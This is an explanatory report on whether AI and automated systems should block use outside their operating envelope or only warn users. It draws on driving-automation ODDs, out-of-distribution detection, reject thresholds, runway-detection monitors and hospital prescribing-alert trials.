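# Should AI Systems Enforce Their Own Limits or Merely Warn the User?

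## Operating envelopes, warnings and blocks

Suppose a carmaker builds a steering assistant for motorways, tests it on divided roads with clear lane markings and no pedestrians, and explains this in the owner's manual. A driver then switches it on in a village street where parked cars hide the kerb and the centre line has worn away. Depending on how the carmaker designed it, the assistant could start as usual, start but display a warning that the street is unsuitable, or refuse to start and leave the driver to steer by hand.

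The same choice arises whenever people use an AI system in conditions its maker did not plan for. They might use diagnostic software on patients unlike those in its test data, ask a chatbot about the law of a country it barely covers, or give an AI agent (a program that takes actions such as sending payments or changing files) a task outside its remit. The designer can enforce the system's limits by technical means, or have the system warn the user and let the user decide. Many designs fall between the two.

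### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions and uses for which its maker designed and tested it. Road engineers have developed the idea furthest, under the name operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

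A feature has a single ODD, which may include many variables, and it works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. SAE International calls the combination of an ODD and a level of automation, from 0 to 5, a usage specification. A typical one is Level 2 driver assistance on motorway-type roads, where the feature steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise constantly. The driver in the village has left that specification by choosing the wrong type of road. A driver who falls asleep on a motorway has left it too, because the level of automation defines what the driver must do.

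The edge of an operating envelope can be blurred. In another example, a Level 3 feature, which drives by itself but may prompt the driver to take over, needs visible lane lines. It crosses a short faded stretch using a digital map and the car ahead, and prompts the driver only when the lines stay missing for longer.

J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. Under it, makers are expected to tell users about the limits of automated driving features, for example in the owner's manual. A car's steering assistant can therefore run anywhere, even if the car has a carefully written ODD.

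Other industries have since borrowed the term. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, defines it to cover any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise uses ODD for the target environment of an AI system in general. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), from the rail industry, proposes using ODDs for all AI applications and describes a model that checks photographs of welds for defects. The model's envelope sets an acceptable range of image brightness and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place.

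The weld model is an easy case, with a few quantities that a camera can measure. Christensen and colleagues point out that the range of a single parameter is often obvious, while the relations between parameters can be almost impossible to write down in advance. A safe landing speed, for instance, depends on weather and visibility. Any ODD remains an approximation of the real conditions. Their own method builds the envelope from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition known to be inside the envelope lends every other condition x an affinity between 0 and 1, which shrinks with distance, and the affinities combine as

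α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

A condition x counts as inside the envelope when α(x) reaches a threshold. The designer sets the threshold using examples held back from the construction and a documented limit on wrongly excluding conditions that belong inside. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how many false alarms (warnings or stops when continuing would have been fine) the design may produce.

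Operating envelopes are harder still to define for general-purpose language models, which aren't designed for one specific use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without an operating envelope their risks are intractable to assess, because they have too many possible applications. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. In place of road type and weather, Khlaaf uses categories that include the field of application, the people involved, how they reach the system, and the protected characteristics of those it may affect. Until someone specifies these for a chatbot, it is unclear what a warning that it is "outside its envelope" would mean.

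*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats the ODD of an AI agent in a bank as one part of a longer description, S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is how much the agent does without a person, O is the ODD (the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction), A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Any claim that the agent is reliable applies only within that description. An agent that recognises a request as outside its domain should halt, refuse or escalate. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction to deal with margin calls.

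### Three kinds of limit

Written envelopes tend to group together limits that exist for different reasons. The definition in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), for example, combines the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, safety conditions that must always hold, and regulatory constraints.

Some limits are limits of competence, beyond which the system does the job badly. The steering assistant, for example, cannot find the lane in the village street. Poor performance may matter a great deal or hardly at all, and the user is sometimes the better judge of which. A traveller translating a menu with a model that handles the language poorly may only want to know which dishes contain meat.

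Other limits are limits of permission, where a rule forbids something the system might do well. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, requires three things: demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others, and an organisation may authorise less than its agent could technically do. A car's ODD can also be partly a limit of permission. SAE International acknowledges in a footnote that an ODD may reflect business considerations such as revenue potential, so a car would not necessarily handle a road outside its ODD badly.

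The remaining limits concern harm to other people. A drone that holds its course accurately can still endanger the passengers of a landing aircraft if that course crosses an airport's approach path.

In the village street, all three could apply at once. They still need separate treatment because each is removed in a different way. Improving the system moves a limit of competence, and whoever made a rule can waive it. A user can accept a risk only for themselves, so the pedestrian in the village still faces the same risk.

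Work on language models and agents draws similar distinctions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals that a model attributes to outside constraints on the system from those it puts in ethical terms, but acknowledges that the two overlap because human ethical values shape safety policies. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes authorisation boundaries, which define what an agent may do, from escalation triggers such as uncertainty or novelty, which determine when it must hand control back to a person. A trigger can go off during an authorised action, for example when an agent with full authority to pay invoices receives one in a format it hasn't encountered before.

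### Declining to work and stopping the person

When the steering assistant will not start, the maker has withheld a service, but the driver can still drive through the village. A car that would not enter the village at all would prevent the driver from doing something they could otherwise have done. Hard limits in some aircraft also do this by capping what the pilot can command. A chatbot that will not answer a question about a drug dose is withholding a service, provided the user can ask a pharmacist.

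Whether a system merely declines or in effect stops the person depends on what else the person can use. For *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that capped first opioid prescriptions at five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. One prescriber described prescribing software that made it impossible to order anything beyond the legal limits. If that software is the only way to send a prescription to the pharmacy, it stops the doctor when it rejects an order. Similarly, a driverless car that declines to continue strands a passenger who cannot drive.

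Refusing to start a task is simple, but a system already at work must act to get out of it safely. Under guidance from the University of York, an automated vehicle must detect that its defined conditions no longer hold, then reach a safe state by either handing control back to a human driver or reaching a condition of minimum risk. Pulling onto the shoulder with hazard lights on would be one such condition. SAE International describes a further fallback, in which the car stops in its lane if the driver does not respond to a request to take over.

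### From notice to block

There are at least six steps between an optional message and a block that nobody can lift. The table applies them to the steering assistant.

| Step | In the village street | Who can lift it | Cost of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | A symbol on the dashboard shows that the road is unsuitable | There is nothing to lift | A glance, if the driver notices |
| Interrupting warning | A chime sounds and a message covers the screen | The user, by closing it | A few seconds and some attention |
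| Required acknowledgement | The assistant starts only after the driver presses "I understand" | The user | One deliberate act, perhaps with a record of it |
| Required reason | The driver must also enter a reason | The user | Time, and a statement that others may read later |
| Reduced function | The assistant controls speed but will not steer | Nobody on this road; steering help returns on the motorway | The missing part of the service |
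| Temporary suspension | The assistant stays off for the rest of the trip | Nobody; it ends by itself | The whole service for that period |
| Release by a third party | The assistant stays off until a fleet manager unlocks it | Someone other than the user | Delay, and the chance that the answer is no |
| Block with no release | The assistant never starts on such roads | Nobody during use; the maker can change the product | The use itself, even when the block is a false alarm |

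The first two steps are warnings. Acknowledgements and required reasons are overridable stops, because users can deliberately lift them on their own. The last four are blocks, although reduced function blocks only part of the service and a suspension is temporary. The steps are ordered by how hard they make it to continue in a single case. An earlier step can still be a greater burden in total, since a doctor who must type a reason fifty times a day may lose more time than they would from one short suspension.

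Existing designs cover most of these steps. *Safety Nudges* (2026) presents a passive notice for chatbots. A second language model checks the conversation and shows the type of problem, its severity and a short explanation. The tool never delays a prompt or changes an answer, and users can continue without resolving a warning. *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) contrasts such indicators with warnings that interrupt a task and require interaction. Requiring a reason is one form of what *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) calls eliciting user contribution, where users must supply more information, reasoning or action than the interface would normally need.

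Designers can also use these steps in sequence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a policy in which software keeps a running risk score for a conversation. Once the score passes a threshold, the system warns the user and asks what they intend. It next adds friction, such as explicit confirmations or a stronger identity check, then routes the conversation to a more conservative model. If the risk persists, it ends the session and saves a record for audit.

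In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts when an action falls inside its envelope, asks when it falls at the boundary, and escalates or abstains when it falls outside. The agent often has to infer where the boundary is, so the confidence it needs before acting alone depends on the action's severity. For an action a with severity R(a), it needs confidence of at least α(R(a)), where α never decreases as R increases. For example, it might rename a file with moderate confidence but require near certainty before moving money.

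In hospital software, "hard stop" usually means a block, but Blackburn and colleagues use it for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before proceeding, which makes it an overridable stop in the terms above. Their "soft stop" is an alert that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. Their interviewees also mixed up the terms, and some administrators said "alerts" when they meant a limit that nobody could exceed. The hospitals also used pre-filled defaults, which show no message and which some prescribers could overtype. Even so, one prescriber believed for a while that the legal limit for acute pain was three days, because the form always came up with three.

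### The two arguments

With these terms in place, the case for enforcement has four premises.

1. The system can detect that it is outside its operating envelope.
2. Warnings are not enough, because too many people go on regardless.
3. Blocking costs less than it saves.
4. The maker is entitled to block.

If all four premises hold, the maker should build the system so that it does not work outside its envelope. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021), which investigates accidents, relied on the first premise in a letter to the American road safety regulator. It wrote that Level 2 systems can already assess a car's location and the type of road, and can determine whether the road suits the system. It wanted manufacturers to limit use to the conditions the system was designed for. For AI more broadly, the corresponding tool is out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods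 for recognizing inputs unlike those a model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using these methods to detect when a system leaves its ODD.

Limits weaken in ordinary use, which supports the second premise. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes how permission for a limited use silently becomes authority for a broader one, as when staff start to treat a summarising tool as an independent check on the facts. On this account, a policy that cannot interrupt the work gives little effective control. Hsu and colleagues similarly ask that platforms for building agents make certain actions unavailable in software, which is a stronger guarantee than a policy against them.

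The third premise is about how the amount of harm avoided compares with the number of false alarms and of cases where the user had good reason to continue. The fourth premise is about rights. It needs less support when the system only declines to work, because makers already choose what their products do, and more when the system stops the user from acting.

The case for warnings takes up the same points from the other end.

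1. The user often knows things about the situation that the system cannot detect.
2. A clear warning gives the user what they need to decide well.
3. Blocking costs more than it saves.
4. The decision to go on belongs to the user.

If these premises hold, the system should say where its limits are and then do as the user chooses. The first premise draws on Christensen and colleagues' point that ODDs are approximations, because an approximate boundary will exclude some good conditions. The slogan for the second is "informed safety", which Romanova (2024) quotes from the British Standards Institution in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It means that someone has identified what an automated vehicle can and cannot do and has clearly told the user. On costs, Blackburn and colleagues report rigidity as a drawback of building the opioid limits into software, since prescribers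 could not adjust an order to a patient's needs or ask a question on the spot.

Tesla stated the fourth premise most bluntly when it told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Romanova also quotes a more general version, that engineers have no moral right to make ethical decisions for users in difficult, high-stakes cases.

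The two third premises contradict each other, and some simple algebra shows what would decide between them. Suppose the system signals that it is outside its envelope on many occasions. On a share q of them, going on would do harm of average size H. The rest are false alarms, where stopping forfeits a benefit of average size L. A block prevents all of the harm and forfeits all of the benefit. A warning does each only as far as people heed it, so let h be the heeding rate when the danger is real and f the heeding rate for false alarms. Replacing the warning with a block then pays when

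(1 − h) × q × H > (1 − f) × (1 − q) × L.

The left side is the harm that people would have done by ignoring justified warnings, and the right side is the benefit they would have kept by ignoring mistaken ones. If people heed both kinds equally often, the heeding rate cancels out and only the frequency and size of harm and benefit matter. Suppose one signal in ten is justified and the harm is twenty times the benefit. The block then does better, because the left side is 2 and the right 0.9, in units of L, before both are multiplied by the share of warnings ignored. If people can tell the difference, and heed 80 per cent of justified warnings but only 10 per cent of false alarms, the left side falls to 0.4 and the right to 0.81, so the warning does better. The calculation treats all harm alike, whether it falls on the driver who chose to go on or on a pedestrian.

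## Detecting that a system is outside its envelope

The case for enforcement depends on a system being able to detect when it has left its envelope. In support, the NTSB pointed out that cars with Level 2 driver assistance can already detect their location and the type of road they are on. These are easier for a car to detect than thick fog or a distracted driver. Similarly, a model that answers questions often can't detect which ones are beyond its abilities.

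### Limits from easy to hard

A map boundary is the easiest limit to detect, because the system only has to compare its position with a stored line. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that engineers can verify and certify monitors that check written rules like this. The check is only reliable if the map is current, and road works can close a lane overnight. In November 2026 California barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three Waymo cars had just driven into an active construction closure, despite corrective action after similar incidents in May.

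Road type is slightly harder to detect. A car can get it from a map, but an error of a few metres can make it confuse a motorway with the service road beside it. Maps also don't usually show that a centre line has worn away, so the camera has to detect that.

Weather conditions have no sharp boundaries, and they can blind the sensors meant to detect them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes three steps for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must classify each condition correctly, conclude that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), and carry out a risk-reducing manoeuvre. If it mistakes heavy snowfall for light snowfall, it fails at the first step and never starts the manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking the rate of missed snowfall for as long as the trucks are in service.

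Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) sees the road only through cameras and includes software to detect when they can no longer see well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined nine crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) found that, in the crashes reviewed, the software missed common conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Crash records can show how detection fails but not how often, because a drive on which the software warned in time may leave no record.

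A system has to infer a user's inattention from outward signs. According to IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, simple systems monitor steering and lane position, while more advanced ones point a camera at the driver's face and eyes. The motoring organisation AAA compared the two approaches in four cars on a Californian toll road. AAA's *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that its researchers drove with their hands off the wheel and their eyes down, and also tried to fool the monitors. Kazmierczak (2022) reported that when drivers in the test looked down, the camera systems alerted them 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems. Neither type switched off the driving assistance. Autoblog (2022) reported that when drivers tried to fool the monitors, a camera system took over two minutes to alert them and a steering-wheel system took about five and a half.

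Drunkenness is even harder to detect, partly because a monitor must distinguish it from drowsiness and distraction. A system that blocks drunk driving would also have to check a great many sober drivers. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) estimated that even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers let through.

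When a question may be beyond a model's competence, there is no outside quantity to measure, but the question's subject is easier to check than the model's ability to answer it. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) keep a language model on topic by comparing it with a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted domain. If the large model assigns its answer a much higher probability than the guide does, the answer is probably off topic. In their illustration, the large model gives each word or part of a word in an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 if the answer belongs to the domain, for a ratio of 2, and 0.01 if it doesn't, for a ratio of 10. The system discards answers whose ratio is above a threshold, tries again a fixed number of times, and then abstains.

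This method also caps the probability of any given off-topic answer, even if the user words the prompt to provoke it. It could stop a health chatbot from helping with tax fraud. However, a false answer about a drug dose is still on topic, and the guide may rate it as ordinary.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is more general. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common ways of getting this score from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. One measures how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of its training examples. The other measures how uncertain the model's choice of category is.

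Li and colleagues argue that neither a model's features nor its confidence measures whether an input is unlike the training data. A model trained to tell cats from dogs has learned only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the model may confidently call it a cat. A photograph that contains two familiar objects can also leave the model unsure which to name, even though it was trained on similar pictures.

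In tests on 14 image models, detection methods based on uncertainty accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar more than 92 per cent of the examples from each of two other datasets. That result is less serious than it looks, because one of the datasets uses the same task and the model may well have answered correctly.

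The main remedies help only partly. Training a model on unfamiliar examples so that it learns to be unsure about them cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10 per cent in one of Li and colleagues' tests. Adding an "anything else" category worked when the unfamiliar examples used in training resembled those that came later. Larger models did better, but even the largest one tested represented some unfamiliar images in ways that no detector could separate from familiar ones.

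Detection can work better when the task is narrow and the designer tunes the detector to it. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on images of plant disease. The best one improved detection over a standard confidence score without making the diagnoses less accurate. Some others became unstable in training, a problem Shah found largely missing from the literature.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that several established detection methods suit particular datasets, so good average scores on standard tests may not carry over to a new setting. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test the related task of predicting how well a model will perform on unfamiliar data. The prediction methods worked for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for all real-world changes. A carmaker would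 therefore need to test its detector in actual fog as well as on images with fog added by software.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss some mistakes and flag some correct outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training data. The reader might get the Chinese sign right, and it might misread a common European one because of a flaw in its training. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that very good detection scores can give a false impression of safety. They propose judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

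### Answering only above a threshold

The reject option targets mistakes directly by letting a model decline to answer, and Chow's rule gives the threshold for declining. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a penalty of c. If the model's best answer has probability P of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − P. The model should therefore answer only when 1 − P is less than c, or equivalently when P exceeds 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from one input to the next, so a medical question could have a different threshold from a question about football.

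If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. It doesn't need an exact estimate because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

The model's estimate of P does need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

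*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real models fall short of an ideal one, which is more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. If an ideal model would get 80 per cent of all questions right, it could answer that 80 per cent without a mistake and decline the rest. If it had to answer 90 per cent, its accuracy would be at most 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89 per cent. Real models do worse, partly because they are more confident in some of their wrong answers than in some of their correct ones.

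Calibration, a common repair, rescales a model's confidence so that, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. This can make a threshold of 0.8 mean what the designer intended. But the usual methods hardly change how questions rank by confidence, so a model that must answer a fixed share of them will decline nearly the same ones as before. Rabanser and Papernot find that improving the ranking requires a richer measure of confidence, such as one that combines several models.

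Most research on the reject option assumes that a model will meet data like its training data, according to *Know When to Abstain* (2025). That assumption may well fail outside the operating envelope, so a threshold chosen on familiar data is least dependable there, even though that is where the designer needs it most.

### How many alarms are true

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A position check compared the aircraft's location and angle with the written ODD. An image check looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail. A third check looked for internal values that differed from those the model produces when it finds a runway correctly.

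The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways, and the model was wrong on about 20 per cent of them. The table gives the monitors' results as shares of all images. The last column is the share of alarms that were true, calculated from the other two columns.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
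| Image check | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal check | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught just under half of the errors, but only about one alarm in four was true, compared with one in five for alarms raised at random. The position check had accurate position data and a written rule to apply, so it could detect the boundary. It still performed poorly because the model was nearly as reliable outside the boundary as inside.

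The written ODD also required clear daylight and no fog or rain. The position check couldn't enforce this because the images came with no information about the weather. When the researchers added fog to the images, the image check rejected many more of them. In the heaviest fog, the model misread 29 per cent of images. The check caught nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected about 94 per cent of the images that the model had read correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, the model misread 39 per cent of images, and the check caught only a small share of these errors, equal to 6 per cent of all images.

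These monitors were simple and chosen to illustrate the approach. The test also used a strict standard for locating the runway, so many of the errors it counted might not endanger a landing. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate too high for safety-critical systems.

### When to block, warn or stay silent

Whether a system should block in response to such alarms depends on the stakes and on how users respond to warnings. The following rule is a simple illustration and does not come from a published source. It extends the earlier comparison of blocks and warnings to include silence, where the system continues without alerting the user.

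Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, H the harm of going on if it is true, and B the benefit lost by stopping if it is false. Users heed a share h₁ of true alarms and a share h₀ of false ones. The average cost per alarm is then:

- Blocking: (1 − p)B
- Silence: pH
- Warning: p(1 − h₁)H + (1 − p)h₀B

Blocking the system is a mistake only when the alarm is false, and staying silent is a mistake only when the alarm is true. A warning can fail in both cases, because some users ignore true alarms and some obey false ones.

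Suppose first that users heed true and false alarms equally often, so that h₁ = h₀ = h. The expected loss from a warning becomes h × (1 − p)B + (1 − h) × pH. This is a weighted average of the losses from blocking and from silence, so it can never be lower than the smaller of the two. Such a warning does no better than a system that blocks on a random share h of alarms and stays silent on the rest. A warning is therefore worth having only if users can sometimes tell true alarms from false ones.

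The next table gives worked examples with invented stakes and heeding rates. Only the value of p in the last row comes from an experiment.

| Case | p | H | B | h₁ | h₀ | Block | Silence | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning users | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Users who cannot tell | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reliable alarm, grave harm | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90 | 9.05 |
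| Runway monitors | 0.24 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1 |

Users in the third row are just as discerning as those in the first, but here a block leads to a far smaller loss than a warning. The users still ignore one true alarm in ten, and at a harm of 100 the resulting loss is much larger than the loss from blocking them on a few false alarms.

More generally, a warning beats both alternatives when

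h₀ / h₁ < pH / ((1 − p)B) < (1 − h₀) / (1 − h₁).

The middle term is the loss from silence divided by the loss from blocking. For the discerning users in the table, a warning is best when this ratio is between 1/9 and 9. In the third row it is 180, far above that range. The range narrows as users get worse at telling true alarms from false ones, and it disappears when h₁ = h₀.

When alarms are as unreliable as those of the runway monitors, blocking is better than silence only if the harm is more than about three times the benefit, and better than warning discerning users only if the harm is nearly thirty times the benefit. That may well be true for a landing aircraft. The choice also depends on whether the pilot can check the alarm. A pilot who can see the runway can probably tell whether the model has misplaced it, but in cloud h₁ and h₀ may be almost equal.

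The rule applies only after an alarm, so it doesn't cover dangers the detector misses. Blocking on every alarm would not have prevented the Tesla crashes in which the software never recognised the glare. A designer can lower the threshold to catch more such cases, but this usually causes more false alarms and so lowers p.

The rule also treats each alarm separately, but people who have dismissed many false alarms may start to dismiss true ones. If h₁ fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first row, the cost of warning would rise from 1 to 3. How often people heed warnings in practice has to be measured.

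Workarounds weaken blocks in a similar way. Suppose one user in ten gets round the block in the third row, whether or not the alarm is true, and then faces the same harm or gains the same benefit as without a block. The expected loss from blocking rises from 0.5 to 9.45, slightly more than the loss from warning. AAA's drivers delayed an alert by minutes using only their hands, head and eyes, so designers can't assume that workarounds will be rare.

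Finally, the rule treats all harm the same, as the earlier comparison did. But when deciding whether to heed a warning, the driver in the village may think mainly of the risk to the car and its occupants.

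## Whether people heed warnings

By the rule above, a warning is worth having only if people heed true alarms more often than false ones. Few studies measure the two rates separately, and most record only how often people carry on after a warning, true or false. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software logs each alert and what the doctor ordered next.

### Two trials in Philadelphia

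Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested a near-block on prescribing the two together. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, most of them resident physicians, to a test group or a control group.

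When a clinician in the test group ordered the combination, a window appeared saying that the software could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways around this. The clinician could enter that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or could leave the software and phone a pharmacist. Clinicians could therefore override the stop themselves for patients at risk of that pneumonia, but for other patients it was close to a block that only a pharmacist could lift.

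The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the test group (57.2 per cent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 per cent). After statistical adjustment, the test group's odds of reordering the drug were about an eighth of the control group's.

Accounts differ on what the control group received. A US government website's summary of Strom and colleagues describes "a less stringent warning", which suggests a message on the screen. The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, instead describes the hospitals' current practice, in which a pharmacist recommended stopping the combination. The university's press release, from Penn Medicine, also refers to the existing pharmacist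 intervention, and HealthExec adds that pharmacists gave this advice by telephone. The control group's 148 "alerts" were apparently orders that met the same conditions but that the software logged without stopping.

The trial therefore compared a near-block with a phone call, so it does not show whether the near-block would have worked better than a good on-screen warning. The ten-minute limit may also have made the pharmacists' calls look less effective, since a call that came after 15 minutes was too late to count.

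The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months, about a month early, because the near-block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately. Some delays lasted up to three days, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the near-block was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave the control group's patients with only the pharmacist's call.

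If the test group had responded like the control group, its 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses instead of 111. The near-block thus changed roughly 85 orders and caused four delays, or one delay for every 21 orders changed. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which a count of orders does not measure. Some of them may also have needed both drugs, as patients with HIV sometimes do.

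The same group ran a second trial at the same hospitals, with 1,963 clinicians, between August 2006 and December 2007. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes an attempt to discourage clinicians from ordering warfarin together with NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The test group had to enter a "reason for override" to continue, while the control group saw passive message boxes advising against the combination, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

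Requiring clinicians to give a reason made no detectable difference. They dropped the order after 114 of 464 alerts in the test group (25 per cent) and 154 of 560 in the control group (28 per cent). The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high in the test group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate benefit to a doubling of the odds.

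The two trials together don't prove that stopping people works and questioning them doesn't, because they also differed in other ways. The control groups received different things, and doctors may have worried less about a painkiller than about the antibiotic. Strom told Penn Medicine that the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic was one of very few known to matter. Still, a clinician could answer the NSAID alert in a few seconds and carry on, whereas the near-block was designed to make continuing inconvenient.

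### Blocks compared with overridable stops

Powers and colleagues at Yale (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in hospital software. Their hard stops are what this report calls blocks, and their soft stops ask for a reason but let the user override them. Only four of the studies compared the two directly, and blocks did better in three, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

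The exception concerned reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both designs worked better than no alert, but doctors renewed the orders equally fast with either. Perhaps a doctor who has forgotten a task needs only a reminder, while one who has decided on a drug needs a reason to change the decision. If so, blocks would improve most on warnings when the user disagrees with the system, which is also when a false alarm does the most harm.

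One of the four studies looked at how hospitals delivered care, and found that a block on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a stop that users could override. None of the four studies compared how often the two designs harmed patients.

Some clinicians worked around the blocks. Ten of the reviewed studies reported on users' experience, and in three of them, users accepted the blocks poorly. In one hospital, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They avoided the template, and documentation did not increase. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment the fastest way they could, even when this left contradictory entries in the record.

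When a doctor overrides an alert, the record shows that they disagreed with it. Entering an invented value can do more damage, because the next doctor may believe it.

### What override rates measure

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds, mostly ones that interrupt the prescriber, and found that prescribing improved in 58. They also cite an older review in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. These findings are compatible because an alert that changes one order in ten can still improve prescribing if that order was a mistake.

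The 58 successes deserve some caution because improvements appeared in 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Of the 10 studies with a separable result for drug-interaction alerts, the kind tested in both Philadelphia trials, 5 found a benefit. All four studies of purely passive alerts found a benefit, but none was randomised.

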